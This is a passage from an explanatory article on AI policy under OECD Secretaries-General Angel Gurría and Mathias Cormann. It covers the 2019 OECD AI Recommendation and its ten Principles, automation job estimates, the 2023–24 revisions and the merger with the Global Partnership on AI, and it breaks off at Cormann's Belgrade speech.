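# OECD Secretaries-General Angel Gurría and Mathias Cormann on AI policy

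## What an OECD Secretary-General can do about AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich, based in Paris. Since 1961 its members have used it to compare their policies, collect statistics and write common standards on subjects such as tax, trade and education. It began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016. In May 2019 the members, joined by six other countries, adopted the OECD Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. The members revised it in 2023 and 2024.

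The Secretary-General leads the OECD's staff. Angel Gurría held the post until 2021, and Mathias Cormann has held it since. Both have spoken about AI on the organisation's behalf. Because the Secretary-General does not make decisions for the member governments, the weight of a statement depends a good deal on whether they had already agreed to it.

### The office and its two holders

The OECD Council makes the organisation's decisions. It has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, and the Secretary-General chairs it. According to an older OECD page, the Council works by consensus, so in practice one determined government can hold up a text that all the others want. Once a year, ministers and heads of government come to Paris for the Ministerial Council Meeting, which a member country chairs instead of the Secretary-General.

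Most of the detailed work happens in more than 300 committees and working groups, where officials from national ministries meet their counterparts. About 40,000 people attend their meetings each year. The Secretariat supports these groups with a staff of more than 3,500, including economists, lawyers and statisticians. It is the part of the OECD that the Secretary-General runs.

The Secretary-General has a large research staff and a public platform, and chairs most Council meetings, but does not fully control even the research. The OECD's trade and agriculture department, for example, says members guide its work through committees, which plan, review and eventually release the analysis. The AI work has followed a similar pattern, with a committee of national delegates approving the OECD's progress reports on the Recommendation in 2021 and 2023.

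The members also choose the Secretary-General, and OECD's *Selection process* describes how they did it last time. The heads of the national delegations interviewed the candidates in December 2020. The chair of the process then consulted members one by one, in confidence, from 7 January to 8 March 2021, to find the candidate who could win a consensus. The Council appointed Cormann a week later. A Secretary-General who is chosen this way, and needs the same governments' consent to stay in office, has good reason not to take public positions that go far beyond theirs.

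Gurría was Secretary-General from June 2006 to May 2021. The OECD drafted and adopted the Recommendation in the last few years of his tenure.

Cormann took over in June 2021 for a five-year term. He had been Australia's finance minister from 2013 to 2020, according to Scoop's *Mathias Cormann Takes Office As OECD Secretary-General* (2021). The Council has since given him a second and final term starting on 1 June 2026 (OECD, 2025), so he can stay until 2031.

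### How a Recommendation comes about

The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how the text was drafted and adopted. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of national delegates since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form a group of experts. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, universities, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council, sitting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May.

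Later changes followed the same process. The committee approved a new definition of "AI system" on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The wider revision of May 2024 was mainly a response to generative AI. It began with a committee report on the Recommendation's first five years, and ministers made the final decision.

The Recommendation's operative clauses mention the Secretary-General only once, where the Council invites him and the adhering governments to disseminate it. The Council instructs the Digital Policy Committee to write practical guidance, give governments a place to compare their AI policies, develop ways of measuring AI and report back. The formal record probably understates what the Secretary-General's staff do, since the Secretariat works closely with every committee and presumably helped write the drafts. But national delegates decided what to send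 to the Council, and the Council decided whether to adopt it.

### The ten Principles

The core of the Recommendation is a set of ten OECD AI Principles. Five of them are values-based and apply to everyone with an active role in building, deploying or running AI systems. "Trustworthy AI", a phrase that both Secretaries-General use constantly, means AI that meets these five:

- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
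- 1.2 Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy expressly part of it. This takes in labour rights, human oversight, protection against misuse, and disinformation that AI amplifies.
- 1.3 Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
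- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and humans should be able to override, repair or retire one that behaves badly.
- 1.5 Accountability. Those who build and run AI systems should answer for them, keep track of data and decisions, and manage risk at every stage of a system's life.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- 2.1 Investing in AI research and development, including open-source tools and open datasets.
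- 2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem, by which the OECD means data, computing power, connectivity and ways to share knowledge.
- 2.3 Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI. Governments should let developers try systems out in controlled settings. They should also keep their rules interoperable, that is, compatible enough for firms and regulators to work across borders.
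- 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation, through training and through support for workers who lose their jobs to AI.
- 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI, including shared technical standards and comparable statistics.

The wording of the ten Principles is soft throughout. The verb is nearly always "should", in places governments need only "consider" a measure, and "as appropriate" occurs seven times. The Principles contain no numerical thresholds, bans on uses of AI or penalties. This makes it easy for governments with very different AI laws to sign the same text, but hard to show that any of them has broken it.

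The definitions that come before the Principles are more exact, and lawmakers have borrowed from them. The current version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The system pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and its outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. The European Union put the updated definition into its AI Act, as the OECD (2024) noted in its five-year report to the Council.

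### What "non-binding" means

The OECD's two main kinds of formal act are Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD calls it a "political commitment" and expects governments that accept it to do their best to carry it out. The AI text is a Recommendation, so Fiona Alexander of the US Department of Commerce was speaking loosely when she called it an "international agreement" in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019).

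A government that accepts the Recommendation is called an Adherent, whether or not it is an OECD member. It undertakes to promote and implement the five values-based principles. It also undertakes to follow the five recommendations in its national policies and its dealings with other countries, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. No court or OECD body can punish an Adherent that does neither.

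A treaty, by contrast, places obligations in international law on the states that ratify it, which is one reason treaties are slow. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation in Strasbourg concerned with human rights, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Two years later, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) opened with a draft resolution in which a committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly was still urging states to ratify the convention so that it could enter into force. The OECD text went from expert group to adoption in about a year.

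It is harder to establish whether a political commitment changes what governments do. When the Principles came out, OECD (2019) cited as a precedent its non-binding Privacy Guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. For AI, the best evidence is in the five-year report. It lists 41 Adherents with a national AI strategy at the start of 2024, compared with only a few countries in 2017, and about 850 policy initiatives reported by Adherents.

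Those totals are imperfect evidence of the OECD's influence, because they come from a survey in which governments describe their own policies twice a year, and a country may write an AI strategy for reasons unrelated to the OECD. Direct borrowing is stronger evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the Principles in their national strategies, and EU lawmakers chose to copy the OECD's definition of an AI system, which gave it legal force in the EU. The OECD does have influence, but it depends on the choices of national governments and parliaments.

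The only formal check is that the Digital Policy Committee must give the Council its next review within five years of the 2024 revision, and further reviews at least every ten years after that. Ten years is a very long interval for a technology that has changed as much as AI has since 2019.

### Who has adhered

Forty-two countries adopted the Recommendation in May 2019: the 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported on the day of adoption that the group included the United States but not China.

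By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Colombia and Costa Rica had since joined the OECD, bringing its membership to 38, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered as non-members. The European Union brought the total to 47, the figure OECD (2024) gave when ministers adopted the revised principles in May 2024.

The Principles most likely now have 48 Adherents. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it as one of ten Adherents outside the OECD, in addition to the 38 members. The OECD's overview page for the Principles still listed 47 in early December 2026, apparently because nobody had updated it.

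The Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and experts that merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, is a different group with a similar number of members. By the OECD's count, it has had 46 member countries since February 2026. Its membership overlaps heavily but not completely with the list of Adherents. India, Serbia and Senegal, for example, are in the partnership but were not among the outside Adherents that the OECD had named by 2024.

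### How to read the speeches

Most of what the public knows of a Secretary-General's views comes from prepared texts. The published text of Cormann's (2026) speech opening the Ministerial Council Meeting in June carries the usual notice, "Check against delivery", meaning that it is a script and he may have departed from it when speaking. Such a script is good evidence of the position the OECD's leadership wanted to take, but weaker evidence of what Cormann himself thinks.

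In the same speech, Cormann presented AI as something the members had asked for. "Your priorities will guide us in the period ahead," he told the ministers, before listing six, including stronger leadership on digital transformation and AI governance. This was partly politeness, since whoever writes the list can choose its emphasis, but it also fits his description of the OECD as "consensus-based" when he was reappointed a year earlier.

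He can speak more freely about evidence that his own staff produce. In June 2026 he used a new OECD database of industrial subsidies, covering 525 companies in 15 sectors, to argue that firms based in China receive much more state support than firms in OECD countries. He presented this pointed claim about a major economy as a finding from the data, without citing any agreement among the members. His proposed response was modest. He said the OECD could provide a platform for talks. His statements about AI, and Gurría's, often follow the same pattern. Their figures are only as reliable as the underlying data, the standards they announce get their authority from the governments that adopted them, and their appeals for governments to do more are not binding.

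The adoption of the Recommendation in 2019 shows the division of labour. The committee had settled the text at its meeting in March. The Slovak Republic chaired the ministerial meeting in May, with Canada and Korea as vice-chairs, so Gurría did not preside. In their closing statement, OECD's *Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development* (2019), the ministers wrote that "we adopted" the Recommendation, and a footnote defines "we" as the OECD's members and the partner countries that had adhered.

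Gurría's job that day was to present and promote the Principles. He gave a speech, and in the press release he predicted that they would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". His argument for them was that AI was causing anxiety as well as bringing benefits, and that governments had to make sure it respected their values and laws if they wanted people to trust it.

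## Gurría, 2019 to 2021: trust as the condition for using AI

On 25 February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted the Principles, Gurría made much the same case at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. His refrain in the speech, which the OECD published as *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019), was "Less artificial and more intelligent!", by which he meant that AI policy should start from people's well-being and inclusion. The speech already contains most of what he would say about AI over the next two years.

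### The argument from trust

In Barcelona, Gurría said that AI was helping doctors and shop-floor managers make better predictions and decisions, and that it performed better when it worked with suitably skilled people. Yearly equity investment in AI start-ups grew twentyfold between 2011 and 2017, to $16 billion.

He gave a longer version in London on 9 September 2019, in a lecture, "AI for Sustainable Development", that the Wheeler Institute for Business and Development organised for London Business School. The OECD's magazine then ran an editorial adapted from it, *Setting course for a human-centred AI* (2019). There Gurría added science and the environment to the list of benefits. He said AI could help firms make products last longer and cut waste, and help countries meet the UN's development goals and the Paris climate agreement. His example from science was Adam, a laboratory robot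 in Wales that he credited with independently discovering a compound that works against malaria. He seems to have confused Adam, whose discoveries concerned yeast genes, with a later robot, Eve, which did the malaria work.

Gurría argued that none of this would fully come about without trust, the "one critical ingredient". Trust required "human-centred" AI, meaning AI that serves people broadly and respects their rights. "I stress the word inclusive," he told the London audience, according to *AI*, London Business School's report of the event. He also wanted AI to be transparent, and someone to be accountable for what it did. He argued that companies could not settle these matters among themselves, so governments had to set the rules, and the OECD's job was to help them.

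Gurría's argument is weakest on trust, because he gave no evidence that distrust was what held AI back. His own editorial suggests a more basic obstacle. He wrote that only 11% of small firms analysed big data and that many did not use even basic digital technologies. Such firms need money, skills and data before their trust in AI makes much difference. Trust is also an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. The Principles describe trustworthy AI, and Gurría mostly assumed that trust would follow.

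He was also less keen on regulation than his Barcelona phrase "rules of the game" might suggest. On 11 March 2019 he opened an OECD summit on digital policy with a speech also titled *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019), in which he warned that rules could do harm by being too strict or too loose. A ban on ride-sharing could make it harder for poor people to get to work, and overly strict limits on data could cut off research on dementia. But "too light a touch" could let power concentrate and even undermine democratic institutions. He was talking about digital technology as a whole. On AI specifically, he asked for a predictable environment that would encourage innovation and protect individual freedoms, but he did not name any use of AI that governments should ban.

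### The risks he named

Gurría discussed discrimination in more detail than any other risk. In Barcelona he warned that AI could carry existing biases, including those about gender and race, into automated decisions. He called the danger of "automatised discrimination" very real, above all in hiring, loan approvals and criminal justice. He also raised the safety of autonomous systems, and said that privacy and security get harder to protect as organisations collect more data.

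In June 2019 he widened the list in his foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book that drew on the work of the expert group behind the Principles. He mentioned growing concern that AI would worsen inequality, climate change, market concentration and the digital divide. The concern about climate contrasts with the London editorial three months later, which presents AI only as a help to the environment.

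The Barcelona speech, the foreword and the editorial do not mention loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to build weapons. Gurría came closest in April 2018, when he accepted an award at Harvard. In the transcript in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award 2018* (2018), he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Gurría agreed that the world had to get AI right, but he moved on to multilateral cooperation without saying what the worst might look like. The risks he did describe mostly came from systems that banks, employers and courts could already buy.

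### What the 14% and 32% measure

The effect on jobs was the only risk for which Gurría regularly gave figures. In Barcelona he said that 14% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation and a further 32% at risk of significant change, a total he described as "half the labour force".

Both figures come from an OECD working paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), *Automation, skills use and training*. They built on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who used expert judgements to estimate which occupations machines could take over and put 47% of US jobs at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini kept the experts' view of which kinds of task are hard to automate, but applied it to individual jobs using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers in 32 countries reported their skills and what they do at work. People with the same job title often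 do different things, which is probably a large part of why Nedelkoska and Quintini's figure was so much lower.

The result is an estimated probability of automation for each job. The chapter on jobs in the OECD's *Going Digital* gives the cut-offs:

| Group | Estimated probability of automation | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | at least 70% | 14% |
| Significant change | 50% to 70% | 32% |

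The high-risk group amounted to more than 66 million workers in the 32 countries, as IZA World of Labor (2018) reported.

These probabilities cover only what machines could technically do. The number of people who lose their jobs also depends on wages, regulation, what customers will accept and whether firms invest. The *Going Digital* chapter describes a large gap between what firms could automate and what they were automating, and calls it "unclear" how much of the risk would materialise. The probabilities also relied on survey data mostly from 2012 and expert judgements from 2013, years before language models could write usable text or code.

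Gurría's wording was sometimes stronger than this allows. In his foreword to the OECD (2019) *Employment Outlook*, published that April, he wrote that 14% of existing jobs "could disappear" within 15 to 20 years. He had given the period as 10 to 20 years in Barcelona and as 10 to 15 in the London editorial. The percentages stayed the same while the period changed, which suggests that the period deserves little weight.

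The OECD later checked the estimates against actual employment. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found that employment grew between 2012 and 2019 in every country it examined. Countries with a higher share of jobs at risk did not see slower growth. But employment rose by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The estimates were therefore a decent guide to which kinds of work would fare worse, but would have been a poor guide to total employment. Part of the overall growth was recovery from the financial crisis, so the estimates were tested in fairly favourable conditions for employment.

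The share of jobs at high risk varied widely by country, from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in the Slovak Republic, and by occupation, from about 1% among chief executives and senior officials to 50% among food preparation assistants.

In July 2023 the OECD (2023) reported that occupations at the highest risk of automation made up about 27% of employment. This figure is not an update of the earlier one, so the two don't show that the risk doubled in five years. The 2023 measure classifies whole occupations and counts those that use more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that AI experts consider easy to automate (South China Morning Post, 2023).

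When Gurría launched the *Employment Outlook*, he said that the OECD "does not envisage a jobless future" but did foresee major challenges, Tech Monitor reported. He was more worried about governments failing to prepare. An AFP report published by BSS, *Rich nations must help workers adapt to automation* (2019), paraphrased him as calling the lack of preparation a social and political time bomb. His main remedy was training. Low-skilled adults, whom automation threatens most, were 40 percentage points less likely to take part in training than high-skilled adults. He also wanted social protection to reach more people outside standard employment.

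He held to this after the pandemic began. In January 2021 he and Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, published *Shaping a new labour market for the post-pandemic economy* (2021). They warned of a "double disruption" as Covid-19 and faster adoption of technology hit jobs together, and again asked for retraining, this time with employers paying for more of it. On 1 February, Gurría spoke at the opening of the OECD's *2021 International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity, and Skills* (2021), in a session on how workplaces could adopt AI in a way that the public would accept.

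### Principles first, then institutions

Gurría wrote in the June 2019 foreword that "no single country or actor has all the answers." He had a fairly clear order in mind for cooperation, in which countries would agree on principles, then get more governments to support them, and then build institutions to help put them into practice. In Barcelona he reported that the OECD's expert group had just settled its proposals at a meeting in Dubai. He called this "an immense achievement", although no government had yet adopted anything.

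G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Japan on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, and endorsed a set of G20 AI Principles. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) described these as drawn from the Recommendation, with the same five values and similar guidelines for policymakers. The G20's endorsement mattered because its members include China, India, Russia and other large countries that had not signed the OECD text.

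The leaders took up the subject in Osaka at the end of the month. Gurría told them, "You are affirming that the AI we want is centred on people", and added that this AI respected ethical and democratic values and was transparent, safe and accountable (OECD, 2019). In their declaration, the G20 leaders committed themselves to a "human-centered approach" but said only that they "welcome" the principles, which they expressly called non-binding. Gurría was right that the G20 had accepted the OECD's language, but he made it sound more like a promise than the governments had.

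The third part of the plan was an observatory where governments could find data on AI and compare policies. In 2018 Gurría had expected it in early 2019, but it opened on 27 February 2020 as OECD.AI. According to the OECD (2020), his chief of staff, Gabriela Ramos, launched the site, and a deputy secretary-general, Ulrik Knudsen, gave the concluding remarks. Gurría is not among the speakers it lists. The launch followed the first meeting of a new network of experts, who were to turn the Principles into practical guidance. By June the site had material on AI policies in around 60 countries.

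The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began outside the OECD. It grew out of the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7, and the two countries formally proposed it at the Biarritz summit in August 2019. It launched on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society would do research and run pilot projects. They started with four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

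The OECD would host the secretariat, which would support GPAI's council and steering committee. It would have a permanent observer's seat on both bodies, and its experts could join the working groups. The OECD (2020) said that GPAI would supply technical work and the OECD would supply policy. Gurría called GPAI "an initiative grounded in the OECD AI Principles" and hoped for "powerful synergies". He also linked GPAI to the pandemic, saying that AI could help the response to Covid-19 if people developed and used it with trust, transparency and accountability.

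The division of labour between the OECD and the partnership it hosted was never very clear, because the OECD already had its own expert network and its own programme on AI and work. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

In July 2020 Gurría took the same message to a meeting of the G20's digital ministers hosted by Saudi Arabia. He asked for AI that respects the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and reminded the ministers that they had "designed and endorsed" principles to that effect, according to Rotenberg (2020), in *OECD's Gurria Underscores AI Fairness at G-20 Meeting*. Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD's own Recommendation five years later.

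Gurría did not mention AI in his farewell speech of 1 June, *Handover Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2021). He said that the financial crisis and Covid-19 had defined his time in office, and added climate change as a third major event. He listed digitalisation among the trends that his successor would have to deal with.

### Whether non-binding principles change anything

Governments can sign the Principles, and companies can praise them, without changing what they do. Any soft standard has this problem, but it is worse for Gurría's argument because he wanted rules to give people grounds for trust. If a biased system turns down the loan applicant from his Barcelona speech, the Principles give her no legally enforceable right to an explanation, and it's hard to see why their existence should make her trust the bank.

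The OECD anticipated the objection on the day of adoption, citing as precedents its privacy guidelines and its Principles of Corporate Governance, which are also non-binding and which became an international benchmark for regulators and investors. Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the same point in his July 2020 article, writing that OECD principles had influenced national law and international agreements. He was not a neutral observer, since he had spoken for a civil society advisory group at the launch of the observatory. In 2020 the argument still relied on an analogy with earlier OECD principles.

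Legislators and treaty negotiators borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system when they could have written their own, which is more direct evidence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use nearly the same wording.

The EU's use of the OECD definition is good evidence that the Recommendation has had some effect, but a definition only settles which systems a law covers, not what their makers must do. EU lawmakers wrote the duties, bans and fines themselves. They may not have needed the OECD to point them towards "trustworthy AI" either, because the European Commission's own expert group had produced ethics guidelines under that name before the OECD adopted its text. The definition they borrowed is also the revised one of 2023, which the OECD Council adopted after Gurría had left. His prediction of a "global reference point" has come true for the vocabulary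 of AI law, but the loan applicant is better off only where a legislature has also given her rights.

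## Cormann, 2021 to 2024: revising the Principles and absorbing the Global Partnership on AI

In his first months as Secretary-General, Cormann talked about AI mainly as an industry. In October 2021, he helped open a discussion of how governments were putting the Principles into practice, held alongside that year's Ministerial Council Meeting. He left regulation to his colleagues and focused on new investment figures, which OECD (2021) published with the rest of his remarks. Venture capital funds had invested more than $75 billion in AI companies in 2020, over a fifth of their total investment that year, and 80% of the AI investment went to the United States and China.

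The only risk he raised was market concentration. His evidence was that the five companies with the largest portfolios owned 14% of AI-related intellectual property. This is weak evidence, since others owned the remaining 86%, and patents are a poor guide to who controls computing power, data or customers.

At the same session, Korea's vice-minister Cho asked how countries could make their legal frameworks for AI "interoperable globally". Roberto Viola of the European Commission, which had proposed its AI Act that April, called interoperability a must. Cormann did not mention it in his remarks, though he later put it at the centre of the OECD's AI work.

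### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023, when the OECD published its yearly *Employment Outlook*, Cormann called recent progress in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) a "technological watershed" for many workplaces. According to the OECD, he wanted longer-term policies on AI at work and more international cooperation. He also told a news conference that whether the benefits for workers outweighed the risks would depend on policy, the Romanian site itmania.ro reported.

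Much of the evidence behind these remarks predated ChatGPT, including an OECD survey of 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Three in five worried about losing their job to AI within ten years, but the OECD found little sign so far that firms adopting AI were cutting jobs. The Irish Times' *OECD says rich economies on cusp of AI revolution* (2023) presented these findings as a warning that mass adoption of generative AI "will trigger a wave of job losses". Cormann's published statement was more careful and did not forecast job losses.

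In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Cormann's deputy, Ulrik Knudsen, attended, and Cormann does not seem to have published any remarks about the summit. Participants discussed whether humans could lose control of AI systems, and that discussion led to one of the main additions to the Principles six months later.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024

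The 2019 Principles suited single-purpose AI systems better than general-purpose ones. A bank's credit model, for example, predicts whether an applicant will repay, and it is fairly clear what the model is for and who is responsible for it. Both are less clear for a large language model, because people use it for purposes its developer never planned and many other firms may build products on it.

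The Council updated the definition of an AI system first, in November 2023. The 2019 definition covered systems that made predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new one adds "content" to the outputs, which puts generative AI clearly in scope, and allows for implicit objectives. This matters for chatbots, which learn much of their behaviour from training data rather than from a complete written goal. The OECD also describes three smaller edits, which clarify that input can come from people or machines, replace "real" environments with "physical" ones, and recognise that some systems keep changing after deployment.

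Ministers adopted the wider revision on 3 May 2024. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared the old and new versions of the five values-based principles and found only three new provisions, one on overriding AI systems and two on misinformation. They classed the other changes as amendments or moved text.

The override provision is in principle 1.4, on safety. If an AI system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, there should be mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it safely. In its five-year report, the OECD justified the provision by citing the Bletchley discussions about losing control. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents the Principles as dealing with "tangible" risks rather than hypothetical scenarios, but in 2024 many people would have called loss of control hypothetical.

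The provision is also weak, because it applies "as appropriate" and does not require anyone to test that the mechanisms work. It is hard to see how it would apply to a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot retire copies running on other people's computers.

Principle 1.2 now also calls for safeguards, such as human oversight, to address uses outside a system's intended purpose and deliberate or accidental misuse.

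The two provisions on misinformation respond to realistic synthetic text, images and video. Under principle 1.2, respect for democratic values now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", by which the OECD means people's ability to get accurate information from a range of sources. One possible mechanism is technology for verifying who produced a piece of content. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, promised to support it at an OECD event on 2 May, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024). Both provisions also call for respecting freedom of expression, and the second applies only "where technically feasible". Governments could therefore sign without agreeing on what counts as disinformation.

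The 2019 text already covered privacy, and the main change in the new version was to add the word to the heading of principle 1.2. The OECD's press release went further, putting privacy first among the challenges that the new version addresses "more directly" (OECD, 2024).

The revised Recommendation makes a small but real addition by listing intellectual property among the risks that AI developers and operators should manage under principle 1.5, on accountability. Governments were then arguing over unlicensed material in training data and over who owns what an AI system produces. The Recommendation does not settle whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, probably because members could agree only to name the risk.

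The same principle now includes "responsible business conduct" and cooperation between developers, their suppliers and the users of their systems. This makes sense for general-purpose AI, because a company that offers a chatbot may not know how its supplier trained the model, and the supplier may not know what the company's customers do with it. The Council also moved the passages on keeping records and managing risk from safety to accountability, since they apply to all five principles. When Giardini and Fritz re-sorted 74 types of regulatory requirement to match, the share under accountability rose by eight points to 32%. The increase came from the re-sorting, not from stricter laws.

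The environmental change is mostly one of emphasis. The 2019 text already mentioned protecting natural environments, and the Council added "environmental sustainability" to the aims in principle 1.1. The five-year report called this "a minor addition", although it also discussed AI's energy and water use. No provision requires developers to measure or publish their energy or water use.

One change weakened the text. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI system were supposed to be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. They should still get enough information for a challenge, but AI developers and operators should now give a plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". (Giardini and Fritz describe this change the other way round.) The loan applicant in Gurría's Barcelona speech therefore has a slightly weaker claim to an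 explanation she can follow. The concession is realistic, because developers often can't explain why a large model produced a particular output.

### Why Cormann put interoperability first

The OECD's press release listed interoperability last among six key changes, but it was the main theme of Cormann's statement in the same release. He said that the Principles were already "facilitating global policy interoperability" and that the revised version would be a "blueprint for global interoperability on AI policy". He also said it would help policymakers keep up with generative AI, but did not single out safety, disinformation or intellectual property.

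The change is modest. The Council added "interoperable" to the heading of principle 2.3. It also added a sentence that asks governments to cooperate across borders and recommends "outcome-based approaches", in which a rule sets the result and leaves firms some choice about how to reach it. The five-year report placed this kind of compatibility between countries' rules at the core of the OECD's mandate.

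Cormann's emphasis probably had a lot to do with what OECD members could accept. By early 2024 the EU was about to adopt one AI law for all sectors. The United Kingdom preferred non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply, and the United States was relying heavily on an executive order and voluntary guidance. The OECD could not make them choose one model, but it could offer shared terms, and Cormann could cite the EU's use of the OECD definition as a success. The OECD had also made an economic argument, warning in July 2023 that fragmented efforts could harm innovation and leave gaps that might start a race to the bottom.

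But a shared definition achieves only part of this. A company may still need a formal assessment before it sells a high-risk system in the EU, but face no equivalent requirement elsewhere. Two countries' rules can also be interoperable when both are weak. For interoperability to work as a safety policy, countries need to agree on some minimum standards, and the Principles are too general to provide them.

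Cormann did talk about safety at Kishida's event. He said that carrying out both the revised Principles and the Hiroshima AI Process was important for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and promised the OECD's help. Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 had agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

### The merger with GPAI

The OECD had hosted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) since 2020, but GPAI needed a new host or a new agreement by the end of 2023. In a concept note for its ministers, GPAI (2024) said that talks to renew the hosting arrangement between Canada, France and the OECD had failed. Members extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and 18 of them formed a group to find a lasting solution.

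The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger in March and approved the details on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to comment, and silence counted as consent. GPAI and the OECD announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* argued in September 2024 that GPAI also had deeper problems. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and their centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. Contributions were small or voluntary, which made the budget unstable and led to high staff turnover. The experts believed they would recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should only help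 to implement it. Brookings blamed this confusion for "a dearth of useful outputs", but it credited GPAI with nearly doubling its membership, from 15 to 29.

Brookings argued that the merger would fix all of these problems, and its case is good on funding. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, and members from outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement.

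Control has also shifted away from Canada and France. The partnership started with 44 member countries, the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their representatives meet at least twice a year as the Plenary, which decides by consensus on the work programme, publications and new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, and ministers meet as the Council to give general direction.

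The merger combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's existing network. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts the combined community at more than 500 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They work in groups on subjects that fit the programme. The Montreal and Paris centres and a newer one in Tokyo continue, funded by their own governments. Experts can still run projects outside the programme, but without money from the partnership's budget and under a separate brand. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. The merger settled the old argument about GPAI's mission largely in the governments' favour. That should reduce confusion, but it makes the partnership less like the independent scientific panel that Canada first had in mind.

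The promise that all members take part on an "equal footing" has limits too. The partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is ultimately part of a budget that the OECD adopts. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, whereas India, Senegal and Serbia joined because GPAI's founding terms already contained the same principles word for word. Brookings considered the group diverse enough to avoid the charge that it was not inclusive, which seems optimistic given that only six members are from outside the OECD.

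Cormann gave his view in December at GPAI's first summit since the merger, held in Belgrade. The July announcement from OECD (2024) had not quoted him. He thanked India and the Slovak Republic for steering the change and said the partnership had "unique potential to make a real contribution" by sharing experience, improving the evidence and developing policy standards. He did not mention the failed talks or GPAI's earlier record. He mostly called the new body the "Integrated Partnership". In their Belgrade declaration, the GPAI ministers confirmed that its official name was GPAI "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

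### The Belgrade speech

The text published by the OECD is Cormann's fullest statement on AI from these years. He began with the benefits, which he called "exciting and enormous". Without giving figures, he cited higher productivity, scientific breakthroughs, more personalised health care and education, better climate models and more precise farming.

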